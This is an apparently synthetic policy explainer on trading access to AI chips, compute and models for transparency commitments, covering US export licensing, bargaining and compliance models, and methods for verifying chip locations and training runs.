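# Conditional access to AI technology in return for international transparency commitments

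## What is offered, what is asked for and who is bargaining

Under conditional access to AI technology, a supplier provides chips, computing power, models or a place in a joint project for as long as the recipient keeps stated commitments. Some of these are transparency commitments, which are promises to disclose information about AI systems, computing or customers, or to let others inspect or test them. The supplier controls access and may be a government, a company, or a company acting under a government's rules. The recipient is the state or firm that wants access.

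In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put one such bargain into regulation as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule let each country in a large middle group import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, between 2025 and 2027. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington. Data-centre companies could exceed the limits if they met strict security standards and followed extensive reporting rules. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, so 50,000 is about a quarter of one per cent of the total. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would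 not enforce the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, but it has continued to trade chips for commitments by other means.

A promise to disclose also needs to specify who receives the information, which can be the supplying government, a body that several countries share, or the public. A customer list filed with BIS may be useful to BIS but provide no information to the neighbours of the country receiving the technology.

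### Chips, models and joint projects

AI chips are processors built to do very many calculations in parallel, and compute is the processing power they provide. Techpoint Africa reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia, AMD and Google sell or use. The US government can control many of these chips because its export rules also cover foreign products made with US technology. A recipient that cannot buy chips can rent time on them over a network, in someone else's data centre. Epoch AI calculates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

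Developers can offer a model in two ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights (the model's trained parameters) on servers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the weights. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come from a small number of developers, largely because training them takes so much compute. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with five of these companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk.

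A joint project combines access to AI technology with land, money and electricity. The largest example in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) is Stargate UAE, a planned computing campus in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati AI company G42 funds and builds the site, while OpenAI and other US firms are to supply and run the models, software and cloud services. Few parties can make such an offer, because it requires chips, export approval and experienced operators.

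What the supplier can take back after a broken promise depends on what it has handed over.

| What the recipient has | What the supplier can still withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | Later shipments | The chips, and any model trained on them |
| Rented compute | The connection | Models and data already downloaded |
| A hosted model | The service, which it can also restore | Answers and code already received |
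| Downloaded weights | Nothing | The model, indefinitely |
| A place in a joint project | Operators, software, hosted models, later chips | The site, and any chips it owns |

A supplier can withdraw access to a hosted model within a day. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, and the company disabled both the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so everyone lost access. Fortune (2026) reported that access was restored about two weeks later. A supplier of open weights, by contrast, has influence only before release, so it must secure any commitment it wants by then.

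### Bans, sales and voluntary pledges

The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes three aims a government may pursue with AI exports: control over the technology, promotion of its own companies' products, and leverage over other states. A ban serves control, but it gives the recipient no reason to promise anything because no promise will lift the ban. An unconditional sale serves promotion, but once the buyer has the goods, the seller can withhold only future orders. Conditional access serves leverage, and it works only if the recipient believes that compliance will bring access and that a breach will end it.

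A regulator can turn a near-ban into a conditional offer by changing how it reviews export applications. For years BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal. In January 2026 it moved chips of the Nvidia H200 class to case-by-case review for applicants who could certify that they met a list of conditions, though it kept the right to refuse any sale.

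Voluntary pledges can be mistaken for conditional access because the promises can look identical. CAISI's agreements provide for testing models before they are generally available. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, if they choose to (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Alston & Bird point out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or pre-clearance requirements, so a developer that declines loses nothing under the order itself. Developers may no longer see it that way, since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order.

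### How an export licence works

Most conditional access to chips is granted through export licences, which are government permissions to send controlled items abroad. Relatively few items need one. The exporter checks whether the export regulations cover its product, finds the product's classification number, and uses that number with the destination, buyer and intended use to determine whether a licence is required. Some transactions that would otherwise need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which BIS's *About Licensing* defines as an authorisation to export under stated conditions without applying. For the rest, the exporter applies for a licence.

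Under *Part 750*, BIS's regulation on handling applications, the agency examines the item, the end use and the reliability of every party, and can draw on intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. The government must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President. The 90 days exclude time officials spend negotiating conditions with the applicant, seeking assurances from a foreign government, or checking the recipient's identity and reliability. If the recipient or its government blocks that check, BIS counts the obstruction in its decision, so being considered requires a degree of transparency.

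Bargaining also takes place when BIS plans to refuse an application. BIS first sends the applicant a notice of intent to deny, in which it gives its reasons and names any changes that would let it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond.

An approved licence generally lasts four years and covers a stated quantity, value, set of parties and use. The exporter holds it and is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those directed at someone else, such as the foreign buyer. The exporter must tell those parties in writing which conditions apply to them. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice and can order that a shipment already on its way be returned or unloaded. Once the chips are installed abroad, BIS has to rely on penalties and on refusing later licences.

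Under the same regulation, if BIS later drops the licence requirement for an item, exporters and foreign buyers are no longer bound by the conditions they accepted on earlier shipments. A reporting duty attached to a chip can therefore end even if no one has breached it or decided that the reporting should stop.

BIS can give companies that buy repeatedly a standing approval, called validated end user status, in place of separate licences. A company with this status has passed review in advance and may receive controlled items as long as it meets its security and reporting duties.

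Licences fit goods better than services. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore lawfully rent the same chip in a third country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that gap by regulating the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the receiving data centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the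 measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules, or roughly 570 chips at the performance ceiling BIS set for chip sales to China that it reviews case by case.

Export controls are even harder to apply to models. The June 2026 order treated remote use of a model as an export, an approach that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel and hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

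### Security conditions and transparency conditions

A supplier may ask the recipient to keep the technology safe, or to let others see how it is used. Security conditions guard against theft and against diversion, which means passing controlled items to someone not authorised to have them. Transparency conditions require reports, test results or inspections. A recipient could meet a duty to lock the server room without telling anyone, but a duty to report who uses the servers requires disclosure.

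The January 2026 policy on chips for China combines security and information requirements in a single application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists nine certifications. Several concern security: no military use, physical protection of the site, and know-your-customer checks, in which the operator identifies its customers and keeps out prohibited ones. Others require information. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, and an independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' performance before each shipment. A few others protect American buyers, including one that caps exports to China at half of US sales of the same product, measured in computing power.

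The categories overlap, since the exporter must also send BIS a description of the customer checks. Even so, the transparency on offer is narrow. None of the nine certifications covers what models the recipient will train, what they can do or how they have been tested. The laboratory provides independent verification, but of the American seller's description of its own chips. BIS learns about the recipient's conduct mostly from statements the exporter passes along, although it says it will routinely confirm relevant parts by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not provide for any report to other governments or the public.

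A supplier that wants to know about dangerous capabilities would have to ask for that information separately, because even strong security conditions do not provide it.

### Who bargains with whom

Governments bargain with other governments. In 2025, for example, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework that links chip exports to Emirati promises to prevent diversion. Governments also bargain with foreign firms, as when BIS grants a data-centre operator validated end-user status in return for ongoing obligations. A government can also set terms for its own AI developers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's models, then exempted certain trusted partners. Developers, in turn, set terms for customers. Anthropic required users of its Fable model to let it keep customer data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get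 around the safeguards.

These bargains are often nested, and information shared at one level can fail to reach the next. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 rests on what the parties call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, it binds the two companies, with input from both governments. Chavez reports that a joint Microsoft–G42 committee is meant to review compliance every quarter and that nobody has released the agreement's text. Microsoft may learn a good deal from this arrangement, but outsiders know about it only from company statements and press reports, and cannot judge whether G42 is complying.

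### Evasion and rival blocs

A recurring worry about such offers is that recipients will accept the conditions and then evade them. The Carnegie Endowment observed in May 2025 that chip smuggling had appeared in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and predicted that new controls would move it again, perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The list fits the prediction, but it reflects an official judgement of risk, not a count of diverted chips. Evasion also directly reduces transparency, because a chip diverted from its approved site no longer appears in the reports.

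The other worry is that countries will refuse the conditions and build or buy elsewhere, leaving separate blocs that share little information. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's policy changes give its partners good reason not to depend on technology they do not control, and that national "sovereign AI" programmes are growing in response. It adds that the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced highly competitive open-weight models despite limits on its chips. Chavez draws the opposite conclusion from the Gulf deals, arguing that conditional access keeps those countries on American technology while Chinese suppliers compete for the same contracts, and that the opportunity is shrinking as Chinese chips improve. Much of this disagreement is about the recipient's outside option, meaning what it can obtain if it turns the offer down.

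## Estimating whether an offer will be accepted and kept

A recipient weighing an offer compares what access is worth, less the cost of the commitments, with what it could get by refusing. Let V be the yearly value of access, C the yearly cost of the commitments and O the yearly value of the outside option. The recipient accepts if

V − C ≥ O

A recipient may sign the agreement and then break its commitments. If nobody notices, it saves C and still enjoys V, so its reason to comply is the risk of losing access. Let p be the yearly chance that the supplier detects a breach and ends access in response. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the recipient gives to next year compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today.

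A breach gains the recipient C straight away. With probability p it also costs the recipient V − C − O in every later year, because it then has only its outside option. Next year's loss has a weight of δ, the following year's δ², and so on, and the whole series adds up to δ/(1−δ). The recipient therefore complies if

p · [δ/(1−δ)] · (V − C − O) ≥ C

Both conditions assume that the recipient is a single decision-maker that knows all five numbers, and that those numbers stay constant from year to year. They also assume that there are no partial breaches, and that a recipient that loses access never regains it and stops bearing C. The second condition also assumes that a breach brings no profit beyond the saved cost, which is often false. For example, a company that resells its chips also earns the resale price, which should be added to the right-hand side.

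### A worked example

Suppose V = 10, C = 3 and δ = 0.9, so that δ/(1−δ) = 9. If O = 5, the recipient gets 7 a year by accepting and 5 by refusing, so it accepts. It complies if p × 9 × 2 ≥ 3, so p must be at least 1/6. Now suppose a rival supplier brings out a better chip and O rises to 6.5. The recipient still does better by accepting, but it has only 0.5 a year to lose, so p must be at least 2/3 for it to comply.

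| Outside option (O) | Yearly loss if access ends (V − C − O) | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Accepts, and complies if p is at least 1/6 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | Accepts, and complies if p is at least 2/3 |
| 6.8 | 0.2 | Accepts, and breaks the promise even if punishment is certain |
| 8 | None | Refuses |

Better substitutes weaken compliance well before they cause refusal. A supplier that only counted signatures would see no change as O rose from 5 to 7, even though keeping recipients honest would have become four times as hard by 6.5 and impossible soon after.

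The refusal at O = 8 also assumes that the recipient intends to comply. A recipient that plans to cheat never incurs C, so it gains by signing whenever V is greater than O. At O = 8 it would sign, receive 10 a year until the supplier caught it, and then go back to 8. Good substitutes can therefore lead recipients that would have complied to refuse, while those that plan to cheat still sign.

Compliance also depends on the recipient's patience, δ. If δ were 0.6, even certain punishment would only just secure compliance at O = 5. δ must also reflect the risk that access ends for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct. If the recipient sees a one-in-five chance each year that the supplier will change its policy and cut it off anyway, δ effectively falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the required p rises from 17% to about 58%. This risk is real for anyone dealing with Washington, which abandoned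 the AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. Chatham House calls recent US chip policy "inconsistent and mercurial", noting that the administration has relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress has pushed to tighten them.

### Chokepoints and substitutes

The outside option depends on how easily the recipient can replace the supplier. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why some suppliers are hard to replace. Global networks often grow unevenly until a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, and several of the most important networks centre on the United States. A state with power over a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). The state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell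 and Newman found that both conditions mattered in two cases, the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

Through the panopticon effect, a government with authority over the large cloud companies could learn a good deal about who uses their compute without asking recipients for any promise, which would raise p. But the information would go only to that government, so other countries would still depend on what it chose to share.

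Farrell and Newman leave the overuse of such power, and its targets' response, for further work. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model that response in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, countries adopt security policies to depend less on a dominant power. Each country may become safer, but together they can split the world economy more than is good for any of them. In the 2024 version of the paper, Clayton and colleagues found that a dominant power's influence rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input. A country can therefore become much more secure by getting a modest share of what it needs from a second source.

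If AI chips follow the same pattern, a rival that supplies a small part of the market could reduce compliance by more than its market share suggests. This is an extrapolation, because the paper's estimates cover financial services, where it locates American power, and manufacturing, where it locates Chinese power. The argument also depends on how good the rival's chips are, since a chip that cannot run the recipient's software hardly changes O.

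### Delivering in stages

Goods already delivered also raise the outside option, because a recipient that loses access keeps them. In the example, chips that would still be worth an extra 1.5 a year after a cut-off raise O from 5 to 6.5 and the required p from 1/6 to 2/3. The problem is much smaller with a hosted model, because the supplier can switch off nearly everything the customer values.

A supplier of chips can reduce the problem by spreading out its deliveries. Suppose that chips last four years, that a full set is worth 10 a year, and that the recipient can fill any gap with substitutes worth 5 a year for a full set. Under one plan, the supplier delivers a quarter of the set every year. If it catches the recipient breaking its commitments this year and stops deliveries, the recipient will have three-quarters of its chips next year, then half, then a quarter, then none. For the first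 two years the recipient is better off than if it had complied, because it still has at least half of its chips and no longer has to keep its commitments. It is worse off from the third year on.

| What the supplier provides | Chance of detection and punishment needed |
|---|---|
| A service it can switch off completely | 17% |
| A quarter of the chips every year | 26% |
| A full set every fourth year | 52%, just after a delivery |
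| One full set, with nothing to follow | No chance is high enough |

These figures leave out spare parts, software updates and legal penalties, which give a supplier some leverage after the chips have shipped. Even so, they show how much difference a delivery schedule can make when the chips, commitments and inspectors stay the same.

Under staging, the recipient has only a quarter of the chips in the first year but bears the full burden of the commitments. This leaves it with 3.25, well short of the 5 it would get by refusing, so it signs only if it trusts the supplier to deliver the rest. A supplier could make signing easier by phasing in the commitments at the same pace as the chips.

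### The supplier's threat and the supplier's promise

The probability p is the chance that the supplier detects a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If a supplier catches half of all breaches and ends access in a third of those cases, p is 1/6. That is just enough when O is 5, but far too low when O is 6.5.

A supplier that needs the sale may well overlook a breach. Cutting off a large buyer costs the chipmaker revenue and can cost the government revenue too. Chatham House notes that when the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200, it also put a 25% tariff on the chip, so the Treasury loses income if a sale is refused. A recipient that knows this will estimate p to be lower than the quality of the inspections would suggest.

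The supplier can strengthen its threat by linking several relationships, so that a breach in one endangers the others. In a separate *Econometrica* article, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that a dominant state can use such joint threats to enforce promises that would otherwise be unenforceable, which makes more exchange possible. If the supplier in the example tied chips to a cloud contract worth another 2 a year to the recipient, with no commitments of its own, the required p would fall from 1/6 to 1/12. But the supplier would also have more to lose by carrying out the threat, so it might be less willing to do so.

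A recipient also has to believe that the supplier will not make new demands later. If C rises from 3 to 5, the surplus in the example disappears. A recipient that expects this next year has little to lose by cheating now.

Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, bases a theory of economic pressure on this kind of expectation. A country that gives way to an adversary loses what it concedes, and it also faces an adversary that will be stronger, or think it weaker, in their next dispute. An ally expects fewer such disputes and can concentrate on the immediate gains and losses. Governments are therefore most eager to use economic pressure against adversaries but win the largest concessions from allies. If a breakdown would hurt the target much more than the country applying the pressure, Drezner predicts significant concessions from an ally but only moderate ones from an adversary. If it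 would hurt both about equally, he predicts that an adversary will make minor concessions and that an ally will not be threatened at all.

Two cases introduce the argument. United Nations sanctions after the 1990 invasion of Kuwait cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet the government gave way only when the sanctions were combined with military threats. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the 1992 election, partly over this dispute, and the next government accepted the terms. The Israeli case is closer to conditional access, since the United States was withholding a new benefit rather than breaking off existing trade. Two cases that differ in so many ways are weak evidence, but *Conflict expectations and the paradox of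 economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) also tested the theory statistically and found strong support for it.

On this account, the UAE should concede more than China for the same shipment of chips, even if both need them equally. Disclosure is also an especially risky concession to make to an adversary, because a list of data centres and their users would remain useful to the supplier in any later conflict, and the country that disclosed it cannot take it back.

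The theory has limits as a guide to conditional access. Drezner assumes that governments act as rational, unified decision-makers, but a government may sign a commitment in good faith and a data-centre company may then find it profitable to break it. The theory also explains how much a target concedes, but not whether it will keep its commitments for years when inspectors are not looking.

An estimate of p from past cases should also allow for cases that never became visible. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede before they begin. Most successful threats should therefore end without sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions thus makes economic pressure look weaker than it is, and a list of suspended chip licences would mislead in the same way.

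A supplier can try to commit to limiting its own coercion. Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant power can gain from such a commitment because other countries are then more willing to join its network. It is hard to make the commitment believable. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the multilateral institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices of this kind, in a system that served American interests and probably left the other members better off than before.

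A shared body that received the disclosures might do something similar for AI. It could hold the supplier to a fixed list of questions and keep the answers out of later disputes, both of which would lower C. If C fell from 3 to 2, the required p would drop from 17% to about 7%. But the supplier might detect fewer breaches because it learned less, or might have to wait for the other members to agree before acting.

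### What climate clubs add

So far the supplier has bargained with one recipient at a time. Transparency about AI has some features of a public good, because a country that reports a dangerous capability or an accident helps others that contributed nothing. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the reporting to others.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied that temptation in climate policy. Members of the proposed club keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so in the terms used above it lowers O, whereas an offer of chips raises V.

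Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10%. For each version, the model searched for a stable membership, in which no group of regions could gain by leaving or joining. With no tariff, no region joined. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secured over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club mostly failed, and even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

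In the calculation for the United States, with a $25 carbon price and no penalty tariff, the country would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club, where it would benefit from other countries' emission cuts without paying for its own. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Most of that change comes from the tariffs the United States would collect as a member, and the rest from the tariffs it would avoid.

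The $100 target failed because a higher carbon price raises the cost of membership but not the penalty for staying out, so at some point countries prefer to pay the penalty. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target. Similarly, a supplier of AI technology could end up with less disclosure if it keeps adding disclosure duties without offering more chips.

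The encouraging results are harder to transfer. Small tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, at least in the estimates that Nordhaus uses, so members are willing to punish, whereas a supplier that withholds chips loses a sale. The study also assumes that countries carry out what they sign, which removes the problem of secret breaches. It assumes that nobody retaliates, which Nordhaus would secure by amending trade law. Each region can only join the one club or stay out, so the model cannot represent a second club with its own chips and rules, the outcome that critics of conditional access fear most.

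### Technology races and what rivals learn

When supplier and recipient are also competitors, access and information can change how recklessly each behaves. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain much like conditional access. A leader and a laggard are both doing AI research, which brings steady benefits, occasional accidents that harm both, and eventually a breakthrough that decides the race. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently.

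Like staged delivery, sharing knowledge piece by piece gives the laggard a reason to keep the deal, but it also gives the leader one. The laggard loses future discoveries if it cheats. The leader has to keep sharing because the laggard never falls further behind and could still rejoin the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments work in some cases, but they can break down because the gap widens while the laggard stays out of the race, and the leader may eventually have no reason to keep paying.

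Whether a bargain is made and kept depends partly on the size of the gap. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and if it is very far behind, the leader may see no need to offer anything. In one numerical example, both sides keep the bargain only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. For some values, the bargain survives even if one side cannot observe the other at all, because secret research is expensive and risks an accident that would reveal it, so a low p may be enough in those cases.

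Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear technology. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether the treaty was meant as such a trade. Their model deals with restraint rather than disclosure, and includes only two players, so the laggard cannot turn to another supplier.

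Whether rivals should learn about each other's progress is the subject of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

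e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is low, luck matters a great deal, and if m is very high, the better performer almost always wins. The winner then uses the technology, with a chance of 1 − s of causing a disaster that hurts both states equally.

If the two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less when they are far apart, but both cut back on safety to get ahead when they are close. In extremely decisive races, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the hostility between the two, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.45 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5 and the laggard one of 0.05. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when races are not very decisive and more dangerous when they are, with the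 change coming at m = 6 in their main simulation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument more than they test it. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme and kept the facts secret. The United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable disclosure might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest and set off the space race.

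The AI race may or may not be decisive enough to make openness risky. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would suggest a less decisive race and favour openness. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. If they are right, publishing capability scores could be risky between close and hostile rivals, and the choice of who receives the information would itself affect safety. The model varies only what states know about capabilities, so it does not cover a promise to disclose safety tests or accidents. It also does not include a shared body that could see the results without passing them to a rival.

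Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out voluntary disclosure, agreements between the states, and the decision whether to enter the race. They take each state's capability as given, but a supplier that sells chips to a competitor may narrow the gap between them. Under such a bargain, the supplier could learn more about its rival but also make that rival more dangerous to race against.

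## Choosing the commitments and the means of checking them

A supplier that asks for more disclosure usually raises both the recipient's cost (C) and its own chance of catching a breach (p). It should therefore look for commitments that the recipient can keep without much burden but would find hard to fake. The six kinds of commitment below are listed roughly from least to most intrusive, though the order varies. For example, a cloud company may object more to handing over its customer list than to letting someone count its chips.

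### From reports to continuous monitoring

Reports of chip locations and customers show how many chips a recipient holds, where they are and who rents them. Under US chip licences, these reports go to BIS, not to other governments or the public. Reporting causes little delay, but a customer list has commercial value and a map of data centres has military value. Someone can detect a false location by checking whether the chip is there. A false customer is harder to detect, because the listed company may exist and pay its bills while someone else uses the chips.

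In an incident report, the recipient describes an accident, a theft of model weights or a serious misuse after it has happened. The lessons help everyone who runs similar systems, which is a reason to send these reports to a shared body instead of a single government. Writing a report takes little time, but it may embarrass the recipient or give the supplier grounds to end access. The easiest way to cheat is to report nothing, and an empty record looks the same whether the recipient is careful or secretive. Concealed incidents come to light mainly through victims, outside researchers and employees. A supplier that wants honest reports should punish concealment more heavily than the incident.

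Developers can also publish safety frameworks and model reports. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and a model report gives the results for one model. Publishing them takes little time and reveals few secrets because the developer decides what to include, but this also lets the developer leave out commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts frameworks without commitments among the signs that leading companies are lowering their standards. Nobody can catch a developer breaking a framework that contains no commitments, so the supplier should name the tests and say which results require action. Anyone with enough access to the model can then repeat the tests and expose a false report.

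Pre-release testing gives a government or independent body its own evidence about an AI model, possibly including evidence of dangerous abilities that nobody outside the company has seen. The developer may have to delay its release (the voluntary US framework allows for up to 30 days of government access) and risks a leak of its most valuable product. The developer can also cheat by submitting a weaker version than the one it releases. Test results are the kind of information that could make close rivals less careful, according to the theoretical model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. An independent tester might therefore tell other governments only whether the AI model passed.

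During an on-site inspection, outside inspectors can count chips, read records and question staff. If the count doesn't match the report, they have direct evidence of a breach. The count doesn't show what the chips are used for, and reading the logs to find out may expose customers' data and the company's methods. A host government might find it easier to admit inspectors from a body it belongs to than officials from the supplying country.

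Continuous technical monitoring relies on devices in the data centre that record what the chips are doing. False reports would show up as a mismatch between declared and measured work. Installing the devices takes time, and if the supplier receives the raw data, the recipient loses nearly all its secrecy. Designers therefore want the devices to analyse the data on site and release only a verdict, which could go to the supplier, a shared body and the public.

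### Confirming where the chips are

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of locating chips. The first is physical inspection, in which inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start immediately, but only if the recipient lets the inspectors in. The second is remote confirmation, which uses the chips themselves to verify roughly where each one is, without a visit.

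The remote method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key (a secret code stored inside it) and sends back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 km away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem closer.

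However, anyone who extracts the key can put it in another machine near the server and send the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and think remote checks will probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

Both methods also depend on a reliable list of chips. Scher and Thiergart would compile the list at the factories, or from declarations that inspectors confirm, and then track each chip. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres because only a few manufacturers make AI chips, while secret data centres may be hard to find and can pool their computing over a network.

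### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a recipient has declared 10,000 chips, but 200 of them (2%) are missing. Each year, inspectors choose n serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is

1 − (9,800/10,000) × (9,799/9,999) × … × (9,801 − n)/(10,001 − n)

Each fraction is the chance that the next chip is present if all the earlier ones were. The result is very close to 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

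| Chips inspected | Chance of noticing if 200 are missing | Chance of noticing if 20 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

The size of the data centre hardly affects the chance of detecting missing chips. If 2% of 100,000 chips were missing, a sample of 50 would still find a gap 64% of the time. If the same chips stay missing and inspectors draw a new sample of 50 each year, their chance of finding a gap rises to 87% over two years and 95% over three.

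In the earlier example, a recipient with an outside option of 6.5 keeps its promise only if its yearly chance of being caught and punished is at least 67%. Inspecting 50 chips gives a chance just below that, even if the supplier punishes every breach it finds. Inspecting 200 is enough if the supplier punishes at least 68% of the breaches it finds.

These figures assume that the operator can't prepare for the visit and inspectors can recognise a genuine chip. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a US prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. Inspectors may therefore need to switch a machine on and have it sign a message with its private key.

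Small losses can also add up. If 25 recipients each lost 200 chips to the same buyer, that buyer would have 5,000. Scher and Thiergart use 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could be combined with others for a large training run.

### Checking for a large training run

A recipient can still break a promise to report large training runs even if all its chips are in place. To check such a promise, Scher and Thiergart would set aside data centres too small to matter and ask the others to account for their computing time. In a year, 10,000 chips provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm the work that used 95% of those hours, about 4.4 million remain, as many as 500 chips provide in a year. The inspectors then have to judge whether an undeclared run could fit into those remaining hours.

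Confirming the declared work is the hard part. Inspectors can re-run some of it and compare the results, but they need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data. Measuring power use is less intrusive, though a well-resourced state might be able to disguise a training run as something else.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of numerical corrections, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow link to the outside could therefore serve users efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not the code.

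A limit on training runs may also become a poor way to identify dangerous models, because better algorithms reduce the computing a given capability requires and developers can improve a model after its main training. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may later have to cover this extra training and the use of finished models. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the risk.

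### Matching test results to the model in use

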